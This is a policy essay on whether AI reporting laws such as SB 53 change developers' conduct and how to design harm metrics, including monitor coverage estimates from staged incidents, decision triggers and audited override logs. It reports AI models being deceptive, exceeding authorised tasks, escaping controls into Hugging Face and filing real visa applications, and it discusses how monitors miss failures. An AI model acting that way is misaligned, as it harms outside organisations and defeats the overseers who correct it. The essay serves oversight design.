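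In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

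SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases such a model, but does not require it to withhold the model. OpenAI may not have wanted to publish an unflattering summary two months after the breach. But it had already decided in 2025, after its sycophantic update, that deception could stop a launch. The reported faults also resemble what the agents had done in July, so people at the company had a recent example of what such faults could cause.

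Staff pressure may have helped too, since more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. Competition normally pushes a company towards release, but this one gave up fairly little because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*.

Anthropic's delay is the hardest of these changes to attribute to a reporting law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the aim was to improve security and alignment. SB 53 doesn't restrict training, and neither will the New York and Illinois laws that start in January.

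Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Perhaps no single incident did, but Anthropic's models had got into outside organisations' systems, and European regulators were asking about it. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned in September over AI's risks. OpenAI's pause in August also made it easier for a competitor to slow down. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web argued that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, which would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI did.

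The six-week delay probably has little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because other research continues in the meantime.

Both companies also let in outside assessors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four groups, including METR. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

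The case that the law changes what companies do is strongest for external evaluation. SB 53 makes large developers state how far outsiders were involved in assessing a model's risks, so a company that involves no outsiders must disclose that. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a company might prefer to get used to outside scrutiny early. The AI Office's requests also covered external evaluation. The EU commissioner in charge disclosed those requests just before Anthropic's announcement, though Anthropic must already have been negotiating with METR by then.

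The August investigation, rather than the reporting laws, could explain why the companies gave outside assessors so much access. It had shown that outsiders could work inside a company and find things the public needed to know, and it had been criticized for its narrow scope. OpenAI also appears to have been responding to a competitor, since its announcement came a month after Anthropic's. None of the laws in force required companies to give assessors this level of access.

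The timing of these changes suggests that SB 53 was not their main cause. They came after the breach, when the law had already been in force for more than six months. There was at least one earlier sign of restraint, in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. In June the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, as CSIS describes. The government's power to cut off a product's customers at short notice is a much bigger threat to a company than a $1 million fine.

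SB 53's most plausible effect was to make it harder for companies to abandon their frameworks or release a model without explaining its risks. That would be useful but could be nearly invisible from outside the companies.

### Checking a published safety claim

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined the claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

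METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities needs a new argument each time it makes them more capable.

METR called the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The claim could therefore be true even if the company couldn't show it. SB 53 probably wouldn't prohibit such a claim, because its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

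METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. This is reasonable because a detailed account of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But a reader who saw only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

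The review shows that a qualified outsider can test the reasoning behind a safety claim. It couldn't measure the risk itself, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could measure smoke from a chimney. It also depended on Anthropic's willingness to share the withheld material. California's officials receive only a summary of the company's assessments of internal-use risk, so they would find it harder to notice the same weakness.

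*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, the law can succeed without changing what companies do, but only if it brings in information they wouldn't have published anyway. It apparently brought in no such information on the most important incident of its first year.

### Data for a causal estimate

To estimate SB 53's effect on conduct, researchers would first need a comparison group. Developers just below the 10²⁶ threshold are the obvious candidates, but there are very few models on either side. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 of three models above the threshold and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The estimates probably miss some recent models, because developers often keep their computing figures secret. Some of the smaller models also belong to companies that the law already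 covers because of their larger models.

The different starting dates of the California, New York and Illinois laws won't help much either in measuring their effects, because all three will cover the same few companies, which are unlikely to run a safer version of a model for one state.

To tell whether SB 53 changed what companies do, researchers would need detailed records from inside each company, including incidents too minor to report. A useful record would list every time a model got around a control, using the same definition throughout and starting at least a year before the law took effect in January 2026. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep activity logs, so evidence about the period before the law may already be disappearing.

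Researchers would have to compare those counts with how much the models were used. Suppose a developer's agents escape four times in 10 million hours of work in 2025 and 12 times in 60 million hours in 2027. The number of escapes has tripled, but the rate per hour has halved. Researchers would also need to know what share of escapes the company detected each year, which it could estimate by staging escapes and counting how many its monitors caught.

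Even a clear fall in the rate could have come from better models, fear of another public breach or pressure from staff. To separate these causes, researchers would need dated records of decisions, such as minutes of the meetings where OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic put off its training run. Bonta's investigation may uncover some such records, but only about a breach that became public, so decisions that went well would remain unexamined.

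## How to design AI harm metrics that govern decisions

For a harm metric to change a company's decisions, the company needs much the same records that researchers would need to judge SB 53. The state laws don't require most of these records. As LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, these laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

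Seven design rules follow from the evidence on older mandates. Each is rated on the evidence that it changes conduct, not merely that it makes the figures more accurate. "Well supported" means at least one randomised experiment and some other evidence point the same way. "Suggestive" means the support comes from natural experiments or single studies with other plausible explanations. "Conjectural" means the rule rests mostly on reasoning and individual cases. Hardly any of the evidence comes from AI developers, so even a well-supported rule could fail when applied to them.

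| Rule | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Use common definitions and denominators | Complaints about data breaches fell in US states that closed a loophole in their definition | Suggestive |
| Cover the whole company, including internal use | Owners of US power plants seem to have shifted emissions to plants that didn't report | Suggestive |
| Count near misses | A reporting scheme worked in aviation, but a copy of it failed on the railways | Conjectural |
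| Have someone independent check the figures | Factories in Gujarat polluted less under auditors they didn't choose or pay | Well supported |
| Let companies compare themselves with peers | American facilities that emitted more than their peers made larger cuts after publication | Suggestive |
| Send the figures to someone able to act | Chinese companies broke pollution limits less often when citizens publicly pressed officials | Well supported |
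| Fix decision triggers before results arrive | Airline captains with targets improved more than captains with feedback alone | Conjectural |

Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Because the complaints came from consumers, companies couldn't lower the number by counting differently. Kesari also found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, who can take them to court. This supports sending harm figures to someone who can act on them.

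AI incidents are harder to define than data breaches. In 2026 Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. One developer might record this as 20 incidents and another as a single fault. A developer that counted only harm would record nothing, because the department processed none of the applications.

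Such near misses make up most of the available data. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But collecting reports doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Staff at English hospitals filed almost 5.9 million reports in a decade, and *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes a lack of evidence that care became safer. American aviation did better with a scheme in which NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects reports from pilots and others, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The railways copied the scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

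Independent checks matter because companies fail to report serious harm as well as near misses. American nursing homes did not report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, according to *Adverse Events*, a list of studies by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

The airline experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing a decision trigger, but the captains lost nothing by missing a target. A trigger has to stop work that somebody wants to continue, and nobody seems to have tested whether companies obey one when doing so is expensive.

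### A count that punishes better monitoring

Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents one year and 50 the next, after better monitoring raised the share of incidents it detects from 20% to 80%. If it reports everything it detects, the actual number of incidents each year is the reported number divided by that year's share.

First year: 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100

Second year: 50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5

Reported incidents rose by 150% while actual incidents fell by 37.5%. Judging the developer by the raw count would penalize it for monitoring more closely. If it had not changed its monitoring, it would have reported only 12 or 13 incidents in the second year and been praised for the steep drop.

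Something similar seems to have happened in American hospitals. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harms that reviewers had already identified. The hospitals had missed 49%, compared with 86% in a 2012 report, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. About a quarter of the patients suffered harm in both periods. The hospitals' own count would therefore have risen from 14 to 51 for every 100 harms, although care was about as dangerous as before.

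Raw incident counts are also a poor way to compare organisations. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates or patient satisfaction in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* They advise against using reporting rates to judge safety. Ranking AI developers by reported incidents would probably also be misleading.

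A developer can estimate its monitors' coverage with seeded tests. A tester from outside the monitoring team stages incidents, for instance by having an agent try to copy a harmless file to a forbidden server, and mixes them into ordinary work. The share of these staged incidents that the monitors catch is the estimate of coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the company's monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, so the method is practical. However, a company that tests its own monitors has an interest in the result.

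The number of tests makes a large difference. The table shows 95% ranges for coverage and the resulting estimates, rounded to the nearest five.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 20 | 50 |
| Coverage with 50 staged incidents a year | 11–33% | 67–89% |
| Estimated actual incidents | 60–180 | 55–75 |
| Coverage with 500 staged incidents a year | 17–24% | 76–83% |
| Estimated actual incidents | 85–120 | 60–65 |

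With 50 tests a year, the developer can't rule out that incidents stayed level or even rose. With 500, the ranges no longer overlap, but they still don't account for chance variation in how many real incidents the monitors catch. If 100 incidents occur and the monitors have a 20% chance of catching each, they will usually catch between 12 and 28. Even if the developer knows its coverage exactly, its estimate will then usually fall between 60 and 140. At 80% coverage, the second year's estimate varies by chance only between about 55 and 70. Incidents probably fell, but the first year's monitoring was too poor for the developer to be certain.

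Staged incidents may also be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose the monitors catch real incidents only five eighths as often as staged ones in both years. Real coverage is then 12.5% and 50%, and actual incidents fell from 160 to 100. Both estimates were too low, but the estimated fall of 37.5% is still correct. The estimated trend is wrong if the bias changes between years. If the developer tuned its monitors to the tester's favourite scenarios in the second year, real coverage might have risen only from 20% to 50%. There would then have been 100 actual incidents in both years, despite the estimated fall. The tester therefore needs new scenarios each time, and the monitoring team shouldn't see them in advance.

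Coverage is probably far from complete. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents they had missed.

### A specification for one metric

The specification below turns the example into a rule for a large AI developer. Its numbers are invented, and a real limit would depend on how dangerous the failures are.

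| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Metric | Estimated control failures over the past 12 months |
| Definition | An AI agent does something its permissions forbid, even if it harms nobody. Each run of an agent counts once, however many forbidden actions it takes |
| Scope | Training, testing, internal use and customers' use on the developer's systems, including work by subsidiaries and contractors |
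| Exposure measure | Hours that agents spend working, by type of use |
| Calculation | Reported failures divided by detection coverage. The cautious estimate uses the lowest coverage in the 95% range |
| Owner | The head of safety, by name |
| Checker | An outside firm that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy. Each year it stages 500 failures and reviews a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed |
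| Trigger | A cautious estimate above 90, or any failure that reaches another organisation's systems |
| Required action | Within 24 hours, the owner suspends the type of use responsible for the most failures, or for the outside breach. It resumes once the checker confirms a fix |
| Override record | Only the chief executive can override. The record gives the figure, the reason, the cost of complying, any objections, and an end date within 30 days |
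| To the board | Figures every quarter, and each override within a day |
| To the regulator | The same figures, plus incident records and test results, and each override within 72 hours |
| To the public | Every year, the reported count, coverage, estimate with its range, agent-hours, and number of triggers and overrides |

With 500 tests, the cautious estimate is about 120 in the first year and 65 in the second, so the developer has to act only in the first year. A trigger of 40 reported incidents would have required action only in the second.

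Using the cautious estimate also removes the incentive to monitor less. If the developer let its coverage fall back to 20% in the second year, its reports would drop from 50 to about 12, but its cautious estimate would rise from 65 to about 75 because low coverage makes the calculation less certain. A developer with weak monitoring would often reach the limit. This may be unfair to a newcomer, so a regulator might allow a year to build up coverage before the trigger applies.

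The limit applies to the total number of failures because that number can grow even while the rate per hour falls. A developer could reasonably object that a fixed total penalises growth, and a regulator might let the limit rise with use for minor failures. But the harm to people outside the company depends on the total.

The required action also has to be one the company would take. If the only response to a bad figure were to shut down every model, the chief executive would override the rule each time and staff would learn to ignore it. Suspending one type of use is more credible and still costs the company enough to matter.

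Something like a trigger already exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's published framework, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had set that level before it tested the model, but it also judged for itself whether the model had reached it. The trigger was also a level of ability, not a count of failures. OpenAI had no such threshold for sycophancy in 2025.

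### Auditing the decision log

A harm metric can be accurate and still not change what anyone does. American hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 recorded patient harms that the inspector general could follow up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. BP's injury rate at Texas City was probably accurate too. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of these figures would find nothing to criticise, so auditors also need to check what managers did with them.

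The auditor would first work out from the raw data when the trigger should have applied, and check the log for a suspension or an override on each date. The auditor would then compare the log with records that the safety team doesn't control. Suppose the developer exceeded its limit four times, and the log shows three suspensions and one override. Computing records may reveal that one of the suspended agents kept running for nine days, which an audit of the number alone would have missed.

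Overrides help show whether a metric governs decisions. If a chief executive overrides nine triggers out of ten, the metric rarely does, whatever the company claims in its annual report. But a company that never reaches its limit may have set it too high. The stated cost of complying also helps the regulator estimate how large a penalty would change the decision.

Managers who know that an auditor will read the log may write less in it, or ask a lawyer to write it. Fixed fields make it harder to leave things out, and sending the auditor a copy on the same day stops anyone from rewriting the reasons once the outcome is known. But a chief executive can still give a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds.

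From 2028, outside auditors could review such logs in Illinois's yearly audits without a new law, but only if developers choose to include their triggers in their published frameworks.

### Candour, change, cost and security

Publication seems to change companies' conduct, but fear of blame makes staff report less. Howell and colleagues found fewer incident reports at hospitals whose staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents, and more at hospitals that kept reports confidential. The correlations are weak (−0.18 and 0.17) and don't show causation. Wei and Heim add that few reporting systems manage both to teach people and to hold them to account, because using fines for accountability discourages the reports that people learn from.

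The conflict is smaller if the two aims apply to different people. A company can publish its totals while keeping the names of staff who reported failures confidential, and the law can penalise hiding an incident more heavily than having one. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Nobody has tested either idea on AI developers. Confidentiality also does not guarantee learning. The inspector general's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that a US scheme for sharing hospital safety data had fallen short of improving safety nationally.

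A fixed definition allows comparisons over time but may miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. A metric with a fixed list of known failures would have missed the new ones. When a regulator changes a definition, it can ask developers to count failures under both the old and new definitions for a year. If the old definition gives 40 failures and the new one gives 60, readers can see that the extra 20 come from the change in definition.

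Comparability also conflicts with local detail. A coding agent with access to a company's servers can do things that a customer service chatbot can't, so a developer's overall failure rate depends on its mix of products, much as a self-driving car's record depends on its mix of roads. Reporting hours and failures separately for each type of use helps. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) argues that regulators should standardise the measures AI companies already use to run their systems, as accountants once did with businesses' own bookkeeping. Managers are more likely to act on a figure they already watch. But companies chose those measures for their own purposes and may not track a harm that costs them nothing.

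Cost is mainly a problem for small developers. If each staged incident took two days of a specialist's time, running 500 would keep four or five people busy for a year. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, but a start-up with 20 staff can't. The start-up could run fewer tests and accept a wider range of uncertainty in the results, or share a tester with other companies.

For security reasons, the specification makes only the overall coverage figure public. A description of the staged incidents that got past the monitors would help an attacker, and later models might learn from it too. The overall figure reveals much less. Companies can still publish accounts of individual failures after fixing them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six such reports, although the company chooses which cases to include.

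### Recent proposals

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, focus on the law's definition of an incident. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone suffers harm, including in models that only the developer's own staff use. An agency would refine the definition over time and could investigate when a report left questions open. For less urgent events, they would accept periodic reports that combine several incidents. They also warn that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly unless the law sets a minimum, such as a required number of staged incidents.

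The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* examines how to implement SB 53 as written. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which government bodies would check. The main aim is still to gather evidence for future policy. One open question is how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) offers voluntary guidance for companies' annual reports. It suggests that companies explain which thresholds determine when an AI problem goes to the board, requires executives to intervene or is disclosed publicly, which comes close to a decision trigger. It also suggests describing how incident data feed back into governance. But a company with no thresholds could follow the advice by saying it has none. Partnership on AI considers AI metrics immature and thinks numbers are often useful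 only with an explanation, which is a fair warning against relying on any single figure, including the one specified above.

Arnold and Llerena's plan looks the most likely of the three to directly change what companies do, because it would give detailed reports to officials who can investigate. There is better evidence for that approach than for voluntary thresholds or for disclosure meant to inform future policy.

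The sharpest disagreement is over whether developers should have to report near misses. GovAI would require it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues for voluntary channels, because serious reports would get lost among minor ones and vague definitions would make companies' figures impossible to compare. The forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the reports, but the English hospitals' millions of reports suggest that its concern about volume is reasonable. Voluntary disclosure can be slow, however. Anthropic disclosed publicly in October that its model had begun filing visa applications in May. Developers could include near misses in a quarterly total and file individual reports only on the serious ones, so that officials would see the trend without receiving a report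 on every minor one.

### When another tool works better

Even a perfect count of a very rare harm is weak evidence of how likely that harm is. Suppose ten developers get through a year without a catastrophe. If each had a 26% chance of causing one that year, all ten would still avoid it about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the clean year rules out only annual risks above 26% per developer. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years for the ten companies, and their models would have changed completely long before then.

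Counting near misses helps predict a catastrophe only if both have the same causes. For example, the number of agents that exceed their permissions may help predict a large-scale escape, but not whether a model that obeys every rule will help a user make a dangerous virus.

Some industries therefore ask for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making structured safety documents a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Unlike a rate, a safety case can address a risk that has never materialised. It also depends on judgement, so it needs a reviewer who understands the evidence and has the power to refuse approval.

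For other harms, governments can do more than require information.

| Tool | Where it works best | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People with power over the company can notice the harm and react | Agents' minor control failures | Nobody may react |
| Liability | A victim can trace the harm to one company and sue | Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot | The company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe |
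| Prices | Officials can measure the harm, and each unit does similar damage | Data centres' carbon emissions | A rich company may pay and carry on |
| Direct safety rules | The harm is severe or permanent, and a precaution is known | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The precaution may go out of date |

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could remove the risk for $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and its shareholders are better off taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, but they would face the same lack of data as everyone else.

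Charging a company for harm gives it a reason to reduce that harm even if nobody reads its reports, and the Indian market in particulate emissions did cut pollution. But the regulator needs a unit to charge for. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while in one control failure an AI may delete a test file and in another it may break into a hospital's computers. If the regulator charged the same for both, the developer would spend its money preventing whichever was cheaper to prevent.

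When one failure could be disastrous, a rule that requires a specific precaution lets regulators act before a count of harms rises. But it is hard to choose the right precaution. OpenAI would have complied with a rule requiring sandboxes, because it had put its models in one before they attacked Hugging Face. The company has since concluded that isolated environments alone can't contain its most capable models, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If a regulator had required sandboxes, it would still have needed to count escapes to learn that they no longer worked.
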